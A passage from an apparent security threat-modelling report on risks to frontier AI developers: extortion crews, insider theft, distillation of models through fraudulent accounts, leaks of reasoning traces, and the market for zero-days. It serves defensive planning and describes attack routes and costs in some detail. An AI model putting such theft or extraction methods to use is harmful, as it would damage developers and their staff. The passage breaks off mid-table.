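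Help from a developer's own government brings the same difficulty, because an agency that helps design the defences learns where they are weak. RAND expects that a company would need help from its national security agencies to reach SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the strictest measures for protecting insights may need government support too. Most developers should probably accept the risk, because an OC5 operation by a hostile state is the more likely danger. In a country whose security services act against domestic companies, however, the help could leave the developer worse off.

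A developer that can't name its own government as a threat in a document that government will read can list the routes of attack instead, such as "a secret legal order served on one employee" or "a host country seizes the building." The security team can then plan for these events without naming any government. It still has to decide who must hear of such an order, which lawyer to call, and which sites should hold no model weights.

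## Extortion crews and politically motivated attackers

Extortion crews have to reveal their thefts because victims pay only if they believe the crew's claims. People who attack AI companies for political reasons usually want an audience too. Both groups are therefore better documented publicly than state intelligence services, which hide their thefts for as long as they can. However, crews exaggerate, and victims who pay quietly may never appear in the public record.

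### How extortion works

An extortion crew can get into a victim's network by tricking or bribing an employee, or by buying a working login from an access broker, a criminal who breaks into companies and sells the way in. Once inside, the crew looks for more powerful accounts, often by searching the company's chat messages and help pages for passwords. It then copies the data the victim would least want made public. Ransomware groups also encrypt the victim's files to stop work, but many crews now rely on the stolen copy alone. The crew then demands payment by a deadline and threatens to publish or auction the stolen files otherwise.

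An extortion gang's threat to publish data doesn't prove that it stole any. In November 2026 a gang called The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on its extortion site with a ten-day countdown. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026) notes that the gang showed no stolen files or technical evidence.

### Lapsus$ and the chip industry

Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were teenagers. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board covers the group's thefts from some of the world's best-defended companies in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023).

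In February 2022 Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia, and it published about 150 gigabytes. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on how well some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. When Nvidia refused, the group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. The stolen files included two of the certificates Nvidia used to sign its software, and other criminals later used them to make malicious programs look genuine. In March the group published 190 gigabytes of source code from Samsung and about 37 gigabytes from more than 250 Microsoft projects.

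The group seems to have earned little from this. The FBI told the Board it had no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, though other experts said some victims did. At least one crew that the Board studied announced a theft while it was still copying files, and the victim cut off its access.

Later crews reached chip makers through their suppliers. In June 2023 the LockBit gang demanded $70 million from TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC said the intruders had breached one of its equipment suppliers, Kinmax, and taken information about how to set up servers. Ransomware had done more damage that February at MKS Instruments, which makes parts for chip-making machines. MKS expected to lose $200 million in quarterly sales, and its customer Applied Materials expected a $250 million shortfall. Such an attack could harm an AI developer waiting for chips even if no one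 breached the developer's own network.

### AI companies and their vendors

The main cases of 2026 began with TeamPCP, a group that hides malicious code in free software that programmers download. The code steals their passwords and keys, which TeamPCP uses to tamper with more software. In *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), a Google analyst described the group as a "peer community" of skilled individuals with no single operator.

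In March TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI models. One victim was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that a gang using the Lapsus$ name then said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The claimed data included 939 gigabytes of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor confirmed the breach but not the gang's account of what it took, and no ransom figure is public. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

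Lapsus$ may be exaggerating when it claims to have stolen four terabytes from one victim. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police estimate the whole TeamPCP campaign led to the theft of at least 300 gigabytes from more than 1,000 organisations, and Lapsus$ claims about 13 times that amount. The police may not have counted what other gangs took with the stolen keys, but a developer estimating its losses should start from its own logs.

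In May, an attack using the same method reached OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malicious code on two employees' computers took a limited number of credentials from the company's source code repositories. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so it had to replace those certificates, as it had after the Axios attack. OpenAI had been introducing controls that would have blocked the download, but the two computers didn't have them yet.

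The French developer Mistral fared worse. TeamPCP said it had about 450 of Mistral's repositories, or five gigabytes of code for training and running models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group asked for $25,000, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything if no buyer appeared within a week. Mistral confirmed that the intruders had accessed a code management system but said they had not reached its core repositories. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that similar code was on sale again in September and that Mistral denied a new breach.

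| Victim | What the attackers took | What they demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | 1 terabyte claimed, about 150 gigabytes published | An end to the mining limit; later $1 million from any buyer of a way around it |
| Mercor, 2026 | Up to 4 terabytes claimed | No public figure |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | A few credentials; signing certificates exposed | No public demand |
| Mistral, May 2026 | About 450 repositories claimed | $25,000 |
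| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customers' access keys, billing records and datasets | No public demand |

The prices are low. Mistral's code works out at about $56 per repository. According to Hackread, TeamPCP also asked $95,000 for 3,800 repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub, or $25 each. The Australian police put the cost of cleaning up after TeamPCP at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a crew's income is a poor measure of the damage it does.

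Criminals can also make money from an AI company without demanding a ransom. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) connects two intrusions at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, with a trade in stolen access to models. The thieves resell the access, and the victim gets the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. Someone who only wants to use a strong model may find a stolen key much easier to get than the weights.

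### Why young crews succeed

Much security software looks for malicious programs, but Lapsus$ and similar crews mostly logged in with real passwords and used common tools, so they looked like employees at work. They phoned help desks, posed as staff who had lost access, and asked for a new password. They sent employees one login request after another, sometimes late at night, until somebody approved one. They also had victims' phone numbers moved to phones they controlled, so they could receive login codes sent by text message. Lapsus$ offered phone company insiders up to $20,000 a week to do this.

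The Cyber Safety Review Board found no use of zero-days. The companies that resisted best used an app or a physical token for the second login check and spotted suspicious account activity quickly. These ordinary measures cost far less than the ones RAND reserves for its higher security levels.

A scale based on budget places extortion crews too low. Lapsus$ had about as many people as an OC3 operation, but many of its methods cost no more than a phone call. Crews also share costs, and some have paid access brokers with cryptocurrency stolen from earlier victims. TeamPCP ran a contest with a $1,000 prize for whoever spread its malicious code furthest, and offered more for any useful access the entrants gained. The prize equals the whole OC1 budget but could get dozens of people working. If one group steals the keys and another uses them, as may have happened at Mercor, neither group's spending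 shows what the two can do together.

RAND's definitions rank an operation by what it can achieve, so a crew's $20,000 budget doesn't by itself rule out OC3 work.

### Would a crew hold weights for ransom?

The size of a model's weights does little to prevent theft unless the developer limits outgoing traffic. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits traffic leaving the systems that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying takes 185 days, longer than most crews would wait.

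A frontier model's weights would suit extortion better than most stolen files, because the developer would lose far more from their publication than a crew could earn by selling them. Suppose publication would cost the example developer $400 million in sales, and paying the crew would lower the chance of publication from 90% to 50%. Payment is then worth up to $160 million to the developer. If the crew thinks it has a 10% chance of getting that sum, a successful theft is worth $16 million to it on average. A $1 million operation would then break even at a success rate of about 6%, before counting the risk of arrest.

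A developer that paid would get only a promise, because it can't check that the crew deleted every copy. American sanctions law can also make the payment itself illegal. The crew would have less to release in instalments than in an ordinary leak. *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) describes how extortionists published material from the unreleased game Grand Theft Auto VI every day for a week in August 2026. Part of a weights file could prove the theft, but it wouldn't run as the full model.

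A crew that only wants to halt a company's work can destroy its models without stealing them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление* that a group called JADEPUFFER has begun to target AI models instead of ordinary data, and that victims lose months of training and spend up to $500,000 on recovery. A frontier developer with a protected backup could restore its weights but would still lose working time.

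Selling a stolen model to one buyer gives it to a single rival or government and leaves most of the developer's lead intact. Leaking it gives it to everyone with enough computing power, including groups that could never have stolen it, and nobody can recall it. Smaller models have already leaked. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. Neither leaker is known to have asked for money. If a model could help someone make a weapon, a leak by teenagers could do more harm than a theft by a careful intelligence service, which would have strong reason to keep its copy to itself.

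### Attackers with a cause

Hacktivists break into or overload computers to make a political point. In November 2023, a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for floods of traffic that disrupted ChatGPT, citing OpenAI's links with Israel. American prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, which also sold its attack tool.

Criminal and political motives often mix. CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber security service, reports that a tampered Mistral software package stole passwords and also carried destructive code aimed at computers in Israel and Iran. According to Krebs, one member of the chat server that TeamPCP used was active in an Australian neo-Nazi organisation. Analysts who assume that a crew only wants money may be unprepared if it starts deleting files.

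Leakers who act on conscience are usually employees. They need no budget because their jobs already give them access, and they may be willing to risk losing their careers or going to prison, as Snowden was. Some may want to expose a danger, and others may believe that powerful models should belong to everyone. An employee who takes a safety concern to a regulator is not an attacker, and California has protected such reports by law since 2026. A company that takes internal complaints seriously gives its staff less reason to leak.

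A few people have turned to violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI said that nobody was hurt and that the attacker also made threats at its headquarters. Police arrested a man from Texas, and federal prosecutors said he was carrying writings about the danger of AI. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that detectives were looking for a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that he appeared in court in July, when new details about his mental health emerged. He had not stood trial by then, and it was still unclear what his motive was or whether he had help.

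In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man formerly involved with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Data centres themselves are also plausible targets. In 2021 a Texan received ten years in prison for planning to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, after he tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI employee.

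Protest belongs in a different category. People went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025, and residents regularly oppose data centres at council meetings. Protesters who block a doorway may be trespassing, but they are not trying to steal a model or hurt anyone. A security team that watches them as if they were attackers would waste its attention and discourage the company's employees from voicing similar worries.

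### Few resources, little fear

| Attacker | Money and skill | Access at the start | Risk it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion crew | Low to moderate | Often bought or tricked | Prison, which young members may discount |
| Hacktivist | Usually low | None | Little, if it works from abroad |
| Leaker acting on conscience | Almost none needed | An employee's | Career, prison |
| Violent opponent of AI | Almost none needed | None | Prison, injury, death |

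Fear of getting caught restrains some of these attackers much less than it restrains most states, which can lose more from a public arrest or a diplomatic crisis than the stolen files are worth. Lanterman (2023) describes an 18-year-old member of Lapsus$ who leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail. In the break-even rule, the expected loss from getting caught is close to zero for a person who doesn't mind prison, and a trial may even give them the audience they want.

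RAND gave armed break-ins low scores partly because it assumed the risk would deter attackers, but that assumption fails for someone willing to be caught. A developer could add a column to its own threat model for how much risk an attacker will accept, like the intensity column in Sandia's matrix.

The column would change what the developer protects. A plan built only around theft gives no reason to guard an executive's home or check who is waiting outside an office, because a firebombing doesn't bring anyone closer to the weights. Employees' addresses also need stricter protection than their market value suggests. Some of the criminals around Lapsus$ published security workers' personal details and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes. If a crew steals and publishes a staff list, a violent stranger can use it too.

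## Competitors and industrial espionage

Unlike an extortion group, a rival developer has the chips, engineers and customers to profit from stolen weights and training methods. But it also has investors and a reputation to lose, and courts can order it to stop using what it took.

A large company has good reason not to order a theft. A four-month lead is worth about $1.4 billion to a rival that spends as much on research computing as Anthropic did in 2025, so a theft with a 20% chance of success has an expected gain of $280 million. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). A scandal that cut that valuation by 1% would cost $14 billion, so a 2% chance of one would cancel the expected gain. A small foreign company with no American business has much less to lose from a scandal.

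### Hiring and published work

Rivals mostly learn from each other legally, by reading papers, studying open-weight models and hiring each other's staff. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When Apple complained that OpenAI had hired hundreds of its people, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that such hiring is legal in California, but that using documents the employees took would not be (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

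The distinction works better for documents than for unwritten knowledge, such as a researcher's memory of which experiments failed. This knowledge can be very expensive to buy legally. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Meta disputed. One such bonus would be ten times the OC4 budget ceiling, though paying it would not be an attack.

Courts have been reluctant to treat recruitment as theft. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation that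 one engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed that version for good in June, reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past work and that a contrary ruling could expose them to liability for doing so.

### Departing staff who take files

Employees sometimes take files without being asked, and a rival may then be sued over a theft it never wanted. xAI also sued Li. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes xAI's claims that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, and later admitted in writing that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

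Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor in 2025. According to Gizmodo, Scale AI accused a former manager of copying more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive after meeting Mercor's chief executive. Mercor said it had never accessed the files.

The largest of these suits concerns devices, not models. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware chief Tang Tan and a former iPhone engineer named Liu. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports Apple's claim that Liu kept a company laptop after leaving, found that a login flaw still let him into Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of files, including one collection of more than 1,000 pages. If that is right, collecting the laptop and closing his access on his last day would have prevented the downloads.

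OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is trying to stop people from leaving. In October, OpenAI alleged that an employee who had returned to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found nothing to support this. Judge Edward Davila said on 14 October that he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's trade secrets. The defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

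### Linwei Ding at Google

In the best-documented theft from a frontier developer, an employee took confidential documents, not model weights, and did so without hacking. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors said he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded it as PDF files, which helped him avoid detection.

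While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left the company.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, and in February 2025 expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and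 ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and at sentencing that Google had suffered no actual loss. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding took thousands of pages from one of the world's best-defended companies over about a year. He got no further because his new start-up lacked the engineers and money to build what the pages described, while an established competitor would have had both.

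In October 2026 the American government also sanctioned his backers under a law against foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant trade secret theft. The sanctions cover Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in these entities.

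### Paid theft in the chip industry

In April 2026 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung researcher, Jeon, to seven years in prison for giving the Chinese company CXMT more than 600 steps of Samsung's process for making advanced memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. CXMT also makes memory chips, so it could use what it received. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) developing the technology. MDToday's *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* reports that CXMT paid Jeon 2.9 billion won ($2 million) over six years, including a signing bonus and stock options.

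Jeon's pay was less than 0.2% of the development cost. At about $330,000 a year, it also looked like an engineer's salary, so a check for bribes would not have flagged it.

CXMT's share of the market for this kind of memory rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in early 2026, according to Son and Kim (2026). Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.4 billion) in sales in one year, Financial News (2026) reports. That estimate appears to come from the fall in Samsung's exports, so it probably includes some sales that CXMT would have won anyway by building factories and cutting prices. Even a tenth of the estimate would be far more than CXMT paid Jeon.

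A company can also face punishment for failing to supervise its staff. Chen Li-ming left the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which sells equipment to TSMC, and got secrets from former colleagues to help his new employer win orders. In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million ($4.8 million), but suspended the fine, according to the Taipei Times (2026). An AI developer's chip and cloud computing suppliers have a similar motive to learn its plans.

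### How distillation works

A distiller needs a model of its own, called the student, and access to a stronger one, called the teacher. It sends the teacher many prompts in the areas where it wants the student to improve, then saves the answers and discards the bad ones. If the answers contain code, it can run the code to check that it works. It then trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts. The distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and train the student on the grades.

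Distillation transfers skills that show in the teacher model's text, such as writing style, programming, using tools and reasoning step by step. It doesn't reveal the teacher's weights, design or training methods, and it transfers little about subjects the distiller never asked about. The student model must already be fairly capable. Early imitations of ChatGPT copied its manner much better than its accuracy, because they were built on small models that lacked the knowledge. But in 2025 a Stanford-led group turned a strong open-weight model into a good mathematical reasoner with just 1,000 worked examples from a Google model.

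Written-out reasoning is especially useful to a distiller, so several developers show customers only a summary of it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI condenses long conversations. The security firm Xint used the flaw to move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

### The September 2026 advisory

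The NSA, CISA and FBI said in their advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. Staff shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched to another route when a developer blocked one.

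Anthropic had published more exact figures in February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could easily reach, so a developer has to link the accounts to see the campaign. The agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and sharing information with other developers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, though customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

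If each of the 16 million answers ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. That total is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The token counts alone can't prove the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but they don't refute it either, because a small amount of good data late in training can matter a great deal.

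The advisory also contains mistakes. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone build on it. The main accusation is still consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI reported earlier, although the agencies may have relied on those companies' records.

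DeepSeek had answered part of the charge a year earlier. In exchanges with reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper, its researchers said its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text.

### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

Developers routinely distil their own large models into ones that are cheaper to run, so the dispute over distilling a competitor's model is about permission. OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to build imitation frontier models, and Anthropic's contain similar limits. A company that accepts those terms and then trains a rival model on the outputs has very probably broken a contract, but the contract would be harder to enforce against a company in Beijing that signed up through a reseller under a false name.

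The law is unsettled on whether distillation is also trade secret theft. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, sets out both sides in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. On one side, American law allows anyone to buy a product and work out how it was made, and a distiller buys answers. On the other, a developer sells answers rather than the model itself so that it can keep the model secret. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a program collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that taking so much by machine could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A distiller could reply that those quotes came directly from the secret database, while a model's answers contain none of its weights.

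American developers also distill each other's models. Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. Tishler notes that checking a model against a rival's answers produces very similar traffic to training on them, so the rival may be unable to prove which one happened. Fake accounts and hidden locations are better evidence of bad faith than the volume of queries, because a company doing ordinary testing has less need for them.

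### Why rivals fit RAND's scale badly

For a rival company, the people, time, budget and access that RAND measures say little about how much harm the theft would do.

| Route | Cost to the rival | Hacking skill | RAND category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a researcher | A salary, sometimes many millions | None | None, since it is legal |
| Employee takes files | Little or nothing | Little | OC3, as an insider |
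| Paid theft, as at CXMT | About $2 million for one person | Little | OC3 by people, OC4 by money |
| Distillation by 16 million exchanges | Perhaps $500,000, plus the cost of training | Little | OC3 by the bill for answers |

Distillation fits the OC tiers worst. Sending questions to a chatbot takes almost no hacking skill, but using the answers takes a research team and a great deal of computing. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, about 300 times the estimated bill for all 16 million answers. Counting that money as the attack budget would put distillation in OC5, alongside operations that can breach networks with no outside connection, which a distiller doesn't need to do. Leaving it out would ignore what makes a rival dangerous. A developer could instead give each attacker a separate rating for its ability to use what it obtains, which would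 be low for Ding's start-up and high for CXMT.

The scale also requires an analyst to decide whether a company is acting alone. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government, and Ding's espionage convictions were overturned because of that distinction. Government awareness of a distillation campaign doesn't raise a company's tier either, because it adds nothing to the company's abilities. The tier rises if a ministry lends its hackers or passes on what they steal. A developer can prepare for a rival acting alone by monitoring usage, running exit checks and limiting who can read what. It can plan for a rival with a ministry's help as it would for any other OC4 operation.

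## Zero-days, spyware and spies: what elite capability costs

A company or gang without state backing can still buy some of a state's capabilities, including zero-day exploits, spyware and the cooperation of individual employees. But nobody openly sells the legal protection that keeps a state's operatives out of prison, so money alone can't give an attacker everything a state has.

### The zero-day market

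Sellers usually offer an exploit, working code that uses a flaw to get into a device or take control of it. Breaking into a modern phone takes several exploits in a row, known as a chain. The sellers are independent researchers and small specialist firms, some founded by former intelligence staff. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes two such firms, Linchpin Labs and Azimuth Security. Azimuth made the tool that opened the dead terrorist's iPhone for the FBI in 2016. The American defence contractor L3Harris bought both firms in 2018 and merged them into Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies.

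Brokers buy exploits and resell them to government agencies and spyware companies without telling the software's maker. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, puts the brokers' commission at about 15% to 17%.

Brokers kept their prices private until 2015, when Zerodium offered $1 million for a way into an iPhone. It had halved the offer by the following summer (Fortune, 2016), but raised it to $2 million in 2019. Crowdfense's top price rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. In August 2025, a new broker in the United Arab Emirates offered up to $20 million for an exploit that could hack any smartphone by text message (Red Hot Cyber, *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions*, 2025).

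| Target | Highest advertised price | Broker and year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | $20 million | Operation Zero, 2023 |
| Phone by text message, with no action by its owner | $9 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| iPhone | $5 million to $7 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| Chrome browser | $3 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| FortiGate or SonicWall company firewall | $200,000 | Operation Zero, 2023 |
| Microsoft Word | $150,000 | Operation Zero, 2023 |

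The phone prices come from Crowdfense and from Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* lists much lower prices for firewall and Word exploits. An intruder trying to reach a developer's servers can therefore buy one of the cheaper exploits. A $200,000 firewall exploit would take a fifth of an OC3 budget, while a $20 million phone exploit costs twice the OC4 ceiling.

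Brokers also advertise prices for publicity, so their lists may not show what they pay. Crowdfense's $30 million fund would cover only three exploits at its top price. But Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said his competitors were probably paying more than their public lists showed (SecurityWeek). Software makers also pay for flaws. In 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million for reporting an exploit chain as powerful as commercial spyware, and bonuses can more than double that.

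### What a thief got for Trenchant's tools

The best public evidence of real prices comes from the case of Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager. He stole eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero under written contracts. He agreed to $240,000 for the first component, $2 million for the second and $500,000 for the last, with further payments for support and updates. The contracts promised him more than $4 million, an average of about $500,000 per component. He had collected about $1.3 million when the FBI confronted him in August 2025.

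Williams agreed to the $2 million sale two months after Operation Zero advertised prices of up to $20 million. Prosecutors have not said which products the components attacked, so the two prices may be for very different goods. But $500,000 matches RAND's example price for a way into Chrome, which suggests RAND's figure is reasonable for ordinary elite tools.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. He had told the FBI that two of the components alone were worth about that much, so the total may be higher. Operation Zero paid him less than 4% of the $35 million. Buying elite work from a willing insider was much cheaper than paying a team of exploit developers.

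Williams stole the code despite earning more than $775,000 in 2024. Trenchant kept it on a network with no outside connection, but Williams had full administrative access and could carry files out. When the FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, the company put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry, and it later fired one of his subordinates. An AI developer whose security chief investigates every leak could also end up putting the thief in charge of the inquiry.

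In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. A later order requires him to repay $10 million, according to *US defense contractor who sold hacking tools to Russian broker*. On the day of the sentencing, the United States also imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk and Operation Zero. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that these included the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers trade secret theft.

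### How elite tools reach weaker attackers

Russia's intelligence services already belong in the top categories, so the sale to Operation Zero did not by itself give a weak attacker strong tools. But Williams found that a South Korean broker was reselling code he had sold to the Russians, and the US Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

An iPhone hacking kit called Coruna gives clearer evidence of tools moving down the scale. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), Google's researchers trace its use through three sets of attackers in 2025:

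1. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of the kit against selected targets.
2. In the summer, suspected Russian spies used the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites.
3. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on a large number of fake financial websites, where it looked for cryptocurrency wallets.

The criminals carelessly published a test version that exposed the developers' internal names for the exploits. They may have had little idea how the kit worked, but it let them break into iPhones by getting people to open a web page. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that the security firm iVerify called the campaign the first known mass attack of its kind on iPhones.

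Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That has led to speculation that Williams was the source of the leak, but nobody has proved it, and Google says it doesn't know how the kit spread.

Coruna was much less effective by the time the criminals got it. In January 2024, Apple fixed the newest flaw that Coruna used to get into phones, so updated phones were safe. Leaked tools therefore threaten a developer most through old devices that nobody updates, including personal phones that employees use for work.

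### How long a flaw stays secret

A 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that flaws discovered by exploit developers stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years before someone else publicly disclosed them. At that average, a $2 million exploit costs about $290,000 per year of secrecy. The study drew on about 200 flaws from one private stock, and a quarter of them stayed secret for less than 18 months.

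Coruna provides newer evidence that is less favorable to attackers. Its makers needed five successive exploits for the first step of the break-in because Apple kept fixing the flaws. The first exploit covered about 27 months of iPhone software, from September 2019 to December 2021, but each of the next four covered only five to seven months. These figures don't contradict the 2017 average, because they measure how soon the makers needed a replacement, and the makers may have held some flaws in reserve for years. They do show the repeated work needed to stay able to hack current phones.

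A buyer who had to replace a whole iPhone chain every six months at Crowdfense's price of $5 million to $7 million would spend $10 million to $14 million a year, more than the OC4 budget. A service with its own developers can spread that work over hundreds of targets. A one-time buyer gets elite ability for a few months and then has to pay again, which is why Operation Zero's contracts with Williams included money for updates.

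### Who uses zero-days

Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, and The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) give the figures for each type of user:

| User | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers, certain or likely | 18 |
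| Espionage groups linked to China | At least 10 |
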